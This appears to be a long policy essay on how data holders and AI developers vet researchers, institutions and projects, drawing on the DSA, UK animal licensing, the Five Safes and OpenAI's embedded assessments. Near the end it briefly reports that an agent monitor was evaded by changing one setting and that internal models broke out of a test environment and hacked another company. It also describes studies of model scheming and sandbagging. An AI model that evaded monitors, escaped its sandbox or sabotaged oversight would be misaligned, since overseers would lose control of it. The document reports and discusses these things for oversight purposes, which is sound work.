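The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has made institutions answer for researchers for many years. Researchers typically request restricted genetic data through dbGaP, an NIH database. According to *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*, a signing official at the researcher's institution usually reviews the request first, and a data access committee then decides whether the proposed use fits the limits on the data. The parties to a model agreement from NIH (2012) are the principal investigator, the institution (represented by its signing official) and NIH.

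FaceBase, a repository of data on how the face and skull develop, shows how such a scheme can divide responsibility within an institution. The person who requests data must be a professor or senior researcher, must directly oversee any laboratory staff or trainees named in the request, and is accountable for following the terms. A doctoral student can therefore take part only under someone senior. The principal investigator, signing official and IT director must be different people, so researchers cannot approve their own requests.

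These signatures take time. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, runs the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), which handles requests for genetic data. Before the change proposed in Broad Institute (2020), signing officials had to review every request in its own format and sign a separate agreement for each committee. In *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS*, Lawson described the older processes as a major bottleneck as requests multiplied.

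By August 2025, the Broad Institute's *Broad Data Use Oversight System* (DUOS) was offering institutions "library card" agreements as a way to cut repetitive work for signing officials. Under these agreements, a signing official approves a researcher once, and the researcher can then send requests directly to data access committees as often as needed. A researcher who wanted data from ten committees would need one signature from the institution instead of ten. The committees still decide on each request, and DUOS helps them with an algorithm that compares the proposed use with the restrictions on the data.

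An official who issues a library card approves a person and may never see what that person later asks for, whereas an official who signs each request at least sees the project. Issuing cards seems reasonable if the official was only checking employment and seniority anyway, and an official at a university with thousands of researchers can hardly know them all. But it removes a point at which someone at the institution might have questioned a project.

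Other schemes require an institution to sign an agreement before any of its researchers can apply. *All of Us*, an NIH programme that collects health and genetic data from volunteers, requires an agreement with the user's institution and requires researchers to follow a code of conduct. Databrary's *Institutions* describes a similar rule for a library of research recordings. The institution decides which of its researchers to authorise, and it must have access to an ethics board that meets standards equivalent to US ones.

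Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, has perhaps the clearest institutional rule. The office lets researchers analyse detailed records about individual people and companies, with direct identifiers removed. Under its *Authorisation of research institutions*, only a permanent research environment with a responsible manager and several researchers or analysts can qualify. The rule excludes shell companies and people working alone, so every user should have a manager and colleagues who might notice a problem.

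Statistics Denmark relies on controls over projects and users as well as on the institution. Its *Rules for data safety under the micro data scheme* requires approval for specific projects and a personal agreement from every user. Users work remotely and do not receive the underlying records. According to Steno Diabetes Center Aarhus' *Onboarding to Statistics Denmark*, a researcher needs an affiliation agreement under the centre's authorisation and a short introduction to data security from its staff. Someone who has used the scheme elsewhere can keep their old user identity but still needs the new affiliation.

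The Danish scheme shows that institutional authorisation can work on a large scale. *Improving access to microdata for researchers* (2025) counted more than 500 authorised institutions, 2,000 projects and 4,000 active users. Most users were researchers at universities, hospitals and similar bodies, but think tanks, consultancies and companies also took part. These counts do not show how often people broke the rules, or whether involving institutions prevented breaches that remote access alone would have allowed.

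### What AI developers ask of institutions

In biology, OpenAI relies heavily on institutions. One reason to check users in this field is that the content of their requests is hard to judge. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that software cannot predict biological function well enough for screening to suffice, and proposes verifying users and monitoring their behaviour, as banks do with customers.

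Besides the internal controls and 24-hour reporting described earlier, OpenAI's general biology programme requires an organisation to report any material change to its application. False information counts as a material breach of the whole agreement, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. The company's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers models with fewer restrictions, but considers only select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls and at what they intend to do. It still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors use.

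OpenAI also has GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for a preview of the model, requires a designated person accountable for safety and oversight. The organisation must give access only to people with a defined, approved need and must withdraw it promptly. The person who submits the form must also pass a government ID check, so OpenAI verifies at least one individual even when it trusts an institution.

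OpenAI defines the institution quite narrowly. Its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that a university email address does not extend an approval to every department or laboratory. A verified owner or administrator of the organisation's account has to accept the terms, and approved users still need permission within the account. US university laboratories without an enterprise agreement apply separately through their principal investigator. This keeps control of access close to people who know the work, but the university as a whole may have examined the work less closely than its name on the application suggests.

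Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) goes further by having a verified principal investigator add the rest of the laboratory. Each laboratory can have one plan, with one to 25 seats, and for-profit companies are ineligible. Anthropic can suspend or close an account if its holder obtained or kept the offer through misrepresentation or abuse, such as adding ineligible people to get more discounted seats.

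The offer's terms set no duties for the university, although Anthropic's general commercial terms also apply. The plan therefore separates two advantages that the case for institutions usually combines. The principal investigator knows the students and can supervise them, but the university has the money and most of the disciplinary power. If a student misuses the account, Anthropic may lose trust in the investigator but have no clear claim on the university.

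Relying on a laboratory head's word may be acceptable here because the plan offers discounted seats on ordinary models, not deeper access. The same word would be much weaker support for handing over a copy of a dangerous model. In August 2026, Anthropic limited biology and chemistry researchers on the plan to its Opus-class models, while the stronger Fable models continued to block professional biology queries. The company was working with the US government on a separate programme for life-science professionals.

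A developer can also tie access to an affiliation without making the institution responsible. Under OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, for example, researchers who change universities cannot take their credits with them and have to apply again.

### Do institutions actually answer?

Lavinda tested how clearly programmes assign responsibility and then followed one award through a university. The study began with 15 publicly documented routes by which academics could get AI access. It excluded two general cloud-credit programmes that did not explicitly mention AI and three programmes whose deadlines had passed. Of the remaining ten, AI companies ran six, academic institutions or a consortium ran three, and a public agency ran one.

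Lavinda coded the public terms in two AI-assisted passes, each done without the other's results. Both found that five of the ten programmes had a hard filter on the type of institution, and that nine stated at least one condition for eligibility. One pass counted five programmes that did not specify who was liable for use and for added participants, and the other counted seven, mostly because they differed on whether duties to manage an account amounted to liability.

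Half of the programmes restricted the type of institution, and at least half left liability unstated. The paper's programme-by-programme results suggest that this gap is smaller where more is at stake. In both passes, Anthropic's life sciences verification programme was recorded as dividing responsibility between the parties. Most of the programmes that left responsibility unstated gave out credits or computing time.

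The two AI-assisted passes agreed more on some measures than on others. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was a perfect 1 for the institution filter, 0.36 for liability, and 0.28 for whether a researcher could go from award to intended use without further action by the institution. The passes found that eight or nine programmes did not clearly establish such a path, but that count includes cases where the path was merely possible or unclear. The passes might also share the same mistakes, in which case even perfect agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

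Lavinda had expected to find many hidden institutional requirements but found only three across the ten programmes. The second part of the study describes trouble that arose after the award, when Lavinda was the principal investigator for a 25-seat scientific workspace at an unnamed US university. The university's policy was for staff to contact its IT service before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda reports contacting the service to ask whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or other unrestricted scientific information, and what approval they would need.

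The system created a ticket, but after 18 days nobody had sent a substantive reply, asked for documents or identified who would decide. The university still had not replied when Lavinda published the paper. This does not show that the university refused the request or that nobody considered it, and 18 days is not very long for a university to review a new tool. It is also a single case, traced by the person who held the award and wanted an answer, and the start date comes from Lavinda's own account.

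Still, the case shows a weakness in relying on institutions that the theory of liability mostly leaves out. An institution can have money, rules and a disciplinary process without having anyone whose job is to decide on requests. Making it liable might slow approvals, since the official who approves a request takes on a risk and gets little of the scientific benefit. Other universities handle the first step more smoothly. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* relayed a similar offer to faculty in August 2026, warned them not to put protected health information in the workspace and directed them to the university's AI guidance.

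Lavinda recommends that access programmes state who is responsible for the people an awardee adds. Universities should publish who makes the decision, what evidence they need, when they expect to respond and how a researcher can appeal.

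## The case for approving projects

A developer can know a lot about a researcher and their university without knowing what the researcher will do with the model. Suppose two scientists with clean records work in the same laboratory. One wants to measure how often a helpful-only model gives wrong medical advice in Welsh. The other wants to fine-tune the same model to test how much it could help someone make a virus more contagious. A scheme that vets only people or institutions would treat them alike, although the second study needs deeper access and would do far more harm if its methods leaked.

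The argument for approving projects is that risk depends mostly on what someone does with a model. An approval should therefore cover a stated purpose, the least access that serves it, and a fixed term. A good project can then justify access that the researcher's reputation or employer would not. The doctoral student in the earlier example has almost no publications, and the university may take months to answer a developer's questions. But if the student needs only the log-probabilities for 2,000 fixed prompts, the developer can read the prompts beforehand and close the account once they have run. If the prompts are harmless, the student's motives hardly matter, because a malicious student would get little more from the study than an honest one.

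Approving projects works only if the developer enforces each project's limits. A written plan constrains honest researchers, but a dishonest one can ignore it if their account opens the whole helpful-only model, so the developer still has to trust the person. With technical limits that match the plan, a narrow approval also reduces the damage when a researcher stops being trustworthy or loses a password.

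### From application to expiry

British law has long licensed animal experiments project by project, and OpenAI's embedded assessments also have narrow scopes. A full project approval has seven steps. The evaluation nonprofit's four-month study of how much a model could help someone attack software might go through them as follows:

1. **Application.** The nonprofit states its question, methods, researchers, end date and the access it wants.
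2. **Test of necessity.** A reviewer asks whether less access would do. The nonprofit wants a helpful-only model with the classifiers off, and transcripts of the developer's own tests. If the transcripts would only save it a week's work, the reviewer might remove them from the request.
3. **Review.** Someone with security expertise judges whether the method can answer the question and what could go wrong if the work leaked.
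4. **Grant.** The developer opens the agreed access to the named researchers and sets technical limits to match.
5. **Amendment.** In the second month, the team finds that the model is surprisingly good at attacking factory control systems, which the plan did not mention. The team asks to add them, and the reviewer considers only that change.
6. **Output check.** Before results leave, a reviewer looks for working exploits and confidential details. Whether the findings embarrass the developer should be irrelevant.
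7. **Expiry.** Access closes at the end of the fourth month, and the nonprofit deletes what it agreed to delete. Further work needs an extension or a new application.

The test of necessity has been part of the discussion about AI access for some years. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what "minimal sufficient access" means for different kinds of safety research. They found that it varied greatly between fields, which is a reason to decide access study by study rather than give every trusted researcher the same package.

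### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has written much of this process into law for large online services. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers get data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. If the data is not public, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator decides which researchers qualify.

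Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the regulator grants successful applicants the status of "vetted researchers" "for the specific research referred to in the application". Although the term sounds like approval of a person, someone who wants to do a second study has to qualify again.

Applicants must meet seven conditions, which Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, summarises in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), often called the delegated act, sets out the detailed rules, including the evidence that regulators should look for.

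| What the researcher must show | Typical evidence | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | An employment contract or other legal tie | Institution |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration about interests relevant to this project | Individual and project |
| Who funds the research | The funder, the amount and the duration | Project |
| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential | A description of safeguards, perhaps with a commitment letter from the organisation | Institution and project |
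| That the study needs the data for the time requested | A description of the data and the reasons for requesting it | Project |
| That the study will help people understand systemic risks or assess measures against them | A description of the planned research | Project |
| Commitment to publish the results free of charge | A commitment from each researcher | Individual and project |

The test of necessity is fairly strict. Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough. If they could get the same data elsewhere, they have to explain why that source is inadequate, for example because it is unreliable.

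The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base then has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide, though it can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets the conditions of access and its start and end dates. It also publishes a summary, so later applicants can see what succeeded.

The company has 15 days to ask for a change, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if giving access would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information. Commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. If the regulator rejects the company's objection, the company can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline to take part. After access begins, the Irish regulator can still end it if a researcher no longer meets the conditions,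 according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

Researchers have no equivalent way to change a request. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), they need a new application to add a team member, extend the end date or use the same data for another study. They also need a separate application for each company and cannot show the data to the peer reviewers of their papers.

Although the status covers a project, the affiliation condition still ties Article 40 to institutions. Coimisiún na Meán accepts that some civil society organisations may qualify, if they do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. But the independent researcher from the earlier example could not qualify, even with a perfect plan.

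Researchers have a looser route to data that anyone can already see on the service. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the company and need no affiliation, though they must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how the Commission, in a decision against X (formerly Twitter), interpreted this route to allow a wide range of methods, including "explorative" studies. The EU therefore checks the researcher and the plan less closely when the data is less sensitive.

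Article 40 will soon apply to ChatGPT. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function and leaves the status of its ordinary chat unsettled. They argue that chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

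Even on a generous reading, Article 40 provides only some of the deeper access that AI researchers want. The Commission's examples of data researchers can request include the results of experiments with new features and records of changes to content moderation systems. At an AI company, similar records might show how its filters had changed. But Article 40 covers data from services already in use, so it would probably not entitle anyone to a helpful-only model or an unreleased one.

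### A slow first year

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe one of the first applications under the new rules. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of them had taken part in a pilot where participants discussed how the procedure should work. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026.

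The application failed on five of the seven conditions. Part of the problem was paperwork, since the team had proved their university posts with documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. But the regulator also found that they had not adequately justified the data and time frames, shown that their security was adequate, or explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data in it. The necessity test and a form of output check therefore stopped the study before it began.

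Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that Article 40 is "an institutional application with a researcher's face". They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A team from several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable for a security incident. If other applicants have the same experience, approving projects will not spare researchers the institutional delays described in the last section.

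Regulators had received only 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concern AI features. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, filed one of the first, to find out how many people still visit websites after reading the AI-written summaries in Google Search.

*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that none of the applicants had obtained access by 20 May. Regulators had still approved no applications in mid-September, more than ten months after the portal opened, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026), a live report of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

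Some of the delay is probably temporary. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, and they were partly testing how the law would work. Much of the work also falls to one regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). But Article 40 cannot yet provide evidence that project limits prevent misuse, because no applications have been approved and no vetted researcher has received data.

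The timetable would also suit AI research poorly. A review that took the full 80 working days would last four times as long as the shortest evaluation Charnock and colleagues recommend, and the developer might release a newer model before the review ended.

### Running the researcher's code

Some projects need sensitive material that its holder does not want to hand over. The delegated act allows regulators to require a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where researchers analyse data that never leaves it. The system's operator must give each researcher a unique login, limit access to the approved data, keep logs and supply enough computing power for the study. Statistics Denmark's remote access works similarly.

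In these systems, researchers can still look at the data. A stricter arrangement prevents this by having the researcher write code and test it on invented data or an open model. The holder reads and approves the code, runs it on the real material, checks the output and sends back only the results.

Project approval could work well for an AI researcher who has trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations, to detect when an open model is deliberately underperforming. The researcher wants to know whether the method works on a closed model. They send the probe's training code and 5,000 test questions to the developer, which runs everything on its own computers and returns an accuracy score and a count of each type of error. The researcher gets an answer that would otherwise require the deepest level of access, without the activations leaving the company.

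The arrangement would also suit other studies with a fixed procedure, such as running a benchmark on several checkpoints or counting how often a filter triggers on a set of harmless biology questions. It would work less well when a person has to read the model's answers and decide what to try next. For example, a human tester looking for ways around a model's safeguards may change approach fifty times in an afternoon. An automated search for such attacks could run inside the developer's system, but its most useful result might be a working attack, which the output check would have to block. Experiments on whether a model helps novices do dangerous work are also a poor fit, since the novices need to see its answers.

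Someone also has to read the output, because limiting its size would protect the model much better than it would protect the public. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, and each run can return at most one megabyte. Copying the weights would take a million runs, which the developer would notice. But dangerous laboratory instructions might take up only a few kilobytes, which a single run could return.

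If the developer runs the researcher's code, the developer sees the test in advance, and the researcher has to trust the developer to run the right code on the right model and report the result honestly. This may be acceptable for basic research, but it is a serious weakness when the research is meant to check the developer's own safety claims, unless an outside body runs the code or can at least inspect the logs.

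### Research that cannot be planned

The main objection to project approval is that researchers often do not know what they are looking for. Someone exploring why a model behaves strangely may find their research question only after weeks of work. If they must state a question before they get access, they may propose a predictable study or not apply.

Access rules can influence what people study. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers in 2023, when GPT-4 was one of the leading models. They found that access considerably influenced which questions researchers pursued, and that some had dropped projects on behaviours that appear only in the most capable models. The effect varied by field. Evaluators could often manage by sending prompts and reading the answers, preferably after fine-tuning the model. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model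 produces its answers, often needed to inspect and change its internal workings.

This evidence is old and concerns limited access in general, not project approval. Interpretability researchers may have been unable to get deep access under any rules.

More recent experience with Article 40 supports the objection more directly. According to Bruns's report of her talk, Weller pointed out that applicants have to imagine what non-public data a platform might hold. The law requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller found them superficial so far. An AI researcher asking for internal records would face the same difficulty, because it is hard to explain why a study needs a document without knowing that it exists.

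Rigid approvals also delay studies that change direction. Suppose an exploratory study changes direction three times, and each change requires a new application that takes 80 working days. The researcher would spend 240 working days waiting, which is most of a year. If a reviewer could approve each change in three working days, the wait would fall to nine days.

Defenders of project approval reply that scopes can be broad and amendments quick. A broad scope could let four named people study how fine-tuning affects a model's hacking ability, using any method they like, on an isolated system for six months. They would not need to predict their findings, and the developer would still know the subject, the people and the limits of the system. Researchers could make small changes, such as using new prompts on the same subject, just by recording them. A new type of hazard or a request to take material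 away would still need a full review.

The broader the approved scope, the less the developer learns from the plan and the more it relies on the researcher's judgement. Permission to do "safety research" for two years is close to individual vetting. Quick amendments to the plan preserve more of the advantage of project approval, but they require expert reviewers who are available throughout a study, and a developer with hundreds of projects would need many of them.

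A developer could also let researchers explore in stages, starting with an open model or a monitored API, where mistakes matter less. Researchers could then use what they found to write a precise request for deeper access. Fewer applicants would have to guess what to ask for, though this approach would not help with behaviours that appear only in the closed model's internals.

### Who chooses the projects

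Whoever approves projects can favour convenient ones. The danger is greater when a developer approves projects than when it vets individuals, because the developer can learn from a project application, but not from an identity check, that the applicant plans to investigate its worst failures.

For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study published by Mozilla, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) read the public material of six developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection) and interviewed outside researchers. They found that the developers, as gatekeepers, could favour research that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less. They also warned that the selection processes might lack the staff or openness to earn trust. The study shows that developers had the opportunity to choose convenient projects, but it does not count how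 often they did, and the developers' programmes have changed a lot since 2024.

A more recent warning comes from the social media company X, which decided for itself which researchers could use its public data under Article 40(12). As Marsh and Seiling recount, it accepted only 4.7% of applications in May 2024. It would ask an applicant for more information on one point and then reject them on another. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures over data access. The low acceptance rate alone does not prove that X was avoiding criticism, since only three people assessed applications, all part-time. But researchers could not easily tell bias from neglect, because they got little explanation and had no clear way to appeal.

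The usual remedy is to use reviewers from outside the company. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme. Article 40's route to non-public data is similar, because a regulator makes the decision and can consult experts who have no ties to the researcher or the company. The company can object only on limited grounds and must give reasons.

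A similar division could work for AI. The developer could object to a study on security grounds, and an outside panel would decide whether the objection was sound. But the panel would need enough information to judge the objection, and the developer usually knows the most about what its model can do. For a biology study on a helpful-only model, the panel might have to read the model's hazardous answers, so someone would have to vet its members too.

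## The case for requiring all three

An outside panel that reads a helpful-only model's answers about viruses needs trustworthy members, a secure place to work and a study that justifies the risk. If a developer fails to check one of these, stricter checks on the other two won't make up for it. A trustworthy virologist with an excellent study can still lose the transcripts to a thief if the laboratory keeps them on an open network. A well-run laboratory can employ someone who means harm. A careful person in a secure building can propose an experiment that is too hazardous to run.

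Most AI access schemes approve either the individual, the institution or the project, and use the other two only to set conditions on that approval. A stricter design requires a separate approval for each of the three and makes someone accountable for each.

### Three licences for one experiment

British law has used this design for animal research since 1986. An experiment on a live animal in England, Scotland or Wales normally needs a licence for the person, one for the project and one for the place. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, the part of the Home Office that issues them, had these in force at the end of 2024:

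| Licence | What it allows | What the holder answers for | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Carrying out certain procedures on certain kinds of animal, under supervision at first | Their own conduct | 13,311 |
| Project | A programme of work and the procedures within it | Using no procedure that a satisfactory method without animals could replace | 2,315 |
| Establishment | Work at a particular site | Systems that keep everyone there within the rules | 134 |

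All three licence holders have duties under the same principle, which is to replace animals where possible, use fewer of them and cause them less suffering. A technician who handles a rat roughly breaks the conditions of a personal licence, and a scientist who plans an avoidable test breaks those of a project licence.

Separate licences also save some work. A licensed person can join a new project without proving their competence again, whereas under the Digital Services Act a team needs a new application to add a member. In 2024 the unit granted 2,164 personal licences, 472 project licences and only two establishment licences.

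The unit learns of breaches from its own audits and from establishments, which it expects to report their own. It recorded 146 cases involving 22,204 animals in 2024, according to *Take Action*, a summary of the unit's report by the campaign group Animal Free Research UK. That is about one case for every 91 personal licences, though the count excludes breaches that nobody noticed or reported.

The Animals in Science Regulation Unit groups cases by what went wrong, and some of the groups correspond to a licence. Its report for 2022 lists failures to comply with a project licence, failures to hold the right personal licence, and work in unauthorised places, as well as poor care and missing food or water. Failures to comply with a project licence take up about seven pages of the list, compared with about five for poor care. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that departing from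 the approved plan is a common kind of breach.

It can also be the largest kind. The cases for 2023 involved 154,094 animals, up from 16,062 the year before. Two-thirds of those animals came from a single case in which the number far exceeded what the unit had authorised. A limit in a licence cannot prevent this unless somebody counts the animals. Cruelty Free International, another campaign group, pointed out that the unit responded with a letter of reprimand.

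The unit can penalise different people depending on which duty failed. Imperial College London's *FOI response IMPFOI 24 158, Instances of non compliance* describes two cases from early 2019. In the first, someone accidentally left two animals in a recovery box overnight without food or water, and the unit reprimanded the personal licence holder. In the second, a person who had finished training but was still waiting for a personal licence took blood from two animals. The unit reprimanded the project licence holder, who also had to retrain.

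The penalties are mostly mild. In 75% of the 2024 cases, the only sanction was advice from an inspector, which the unit reserves for minor breaches with no intent to evade the law. The next sanction up is a letter, which the unit can use as evidence if there is another breach within five years. The unit can also change a licence or, in rare cases, refer someone for prosecution. Animal Aid, which also campaigns against animal experiments, says that nobody has ever been prosecuted for harming an animal in a laboratory.

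These figures cannot show whether three licences prevent more breaches than one would, because every establishment in the country works under the three-licence system. The better-supported benefit is that each duty has a named holder, so the regulator knows whom to approach when something goes wrong.

### The Five Safes

Organisations that let researchers use confidential statistics often divide the decision about access into more parts. Staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised the Five Safes framework in the early 2000s, and statistical agencies in several other countries have since adopted it. It separates the people and the project from the settings, data and outputs, which the data holder controls more directly.

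| | Question for a statistics office | Likely equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Vetting each evaluator |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Agreeing the question and the access it needs |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent unauthorised use? | Company laptops, or a monitored API |
| Safe data | Could the data identify someone? | Giving only the checkpoints and records the study needs |
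| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Checking reports for hazards and trade secrets |

The Five Safes table has no row for the researcher's employer. Some of what an employer offers, such as secure computers, comes under settings, and the data holder can often supply that itself. But an employer can also discipline its staff and pay damages, and neither fits anywhere in the table. A developer that adopted the Five Safes would still have to decide whether it wanted an institution to answer for its staff.

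The framework also weakens the claim that no check can replace another. Data holders can relax one control if they tighten the others. For example, they can set fewer requirements for a researcher who never takes a copy home. But they always have to trust researchers to some extent, because people can remember what they read.

The Digital Economy Act 2017 put much of this into British law. It allows public authorities to share data for research once they have removed details that identify people and the UK Statistics Authority has accredited the researcher, the project and the organisation that prepares or hosts the data. Researchers need a degree with enough quantitative content or about three years of relevant experience, and they must pass a training course and sign a declaration. Their accreditation lasts five years, but each new project needs its own approval and must serve the public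 interest. Someone who unlawfully discloses personal information can go to prison for up to two years.

The Act requires three approvals, but the third covers the organisation that handles the data rather than the researcher's employer. An AI developer that hosts evaluators in its own offices is in a similar position to the data handler, because it controls the setting in which they work.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

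Some risks depend on how a developer uses its models internally, and outsiders can hardly test these through an API. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), describes what happened when a developer first let an evaluator in. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting disguised the agents' traffic, so the monitor ignored it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

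That summer, OpenAI's internal models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days but could not query the model involved.

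In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, an interpretability company; METR; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that combines trust in an institution, individuals and a project. The two organisations have an agreement under which OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The project is a six-week study, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. If an evaluator resigned halfway through, OpenAI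 could presumably vet a replacement without changing the agreement or the study.

Apollo's project is larger. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align or control them or their successors. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published before the pilot, the organisation set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

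1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

The pilot tests versions of all four claims. Stating claims in advance makes it easier to decide what access a study needs. Testing the first claim requires training data and checkpoints, while testing the third requires records of how the company has used the model. Stating claims in advance also makes failure visible, because Apollo can name a claim it could not test.

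METR's first study is limited to misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards), but METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will use its tools to analyse what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. Goodfire may still improve safety, but its study is weaker evidence of independent oversight.

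### What the evaluators can publish

Evaluators have more freedom to publish than OpenAI's outside testers had a year earlier. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

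It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction is serious because risks from unreleased models are one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will have to rely on the committee to act on them.

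Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned by talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

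In principles it released in September, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay with an end date is reasonable when a report describes a way past a company's safeguards.

### Whether the scope is too narrow

Many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could deter someone who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing.

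Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before, argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He objected to limiting auditors' access to a particular project, but not to OpenAI vetting them or signing agreements with their employers.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, because an evaluator can see very sensitive material but only within a small area. Transluce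 wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and it plans to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Charnock and colleagues had published detailed recommendations in September, two months before the programme began. These are some of the main differences:

| | GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous, with shorter reviews as a stopgap | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
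| Access | Equal to that of staff who do similar work | Selected models, records and employees |
| Requests for more | Granted unless the developer gives a specific reason | OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report the outcome |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every three months | Two from Apollo and a final one from Transluce |
| Unresolved concerns | A senior safety employee, then the board or a similar body | For Transluce, a contact at OpenAI, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

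Charnock and colleagues would place strict controls on people and settings so that the scope of access could be broader. They suggest vetting evaluators, making them use company devices and restricting what they take away. A cooling-off period could stop evaluators from going straight to a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, have to wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely than an employee to pass secrets to a rival, since employees may be free to join one directly.

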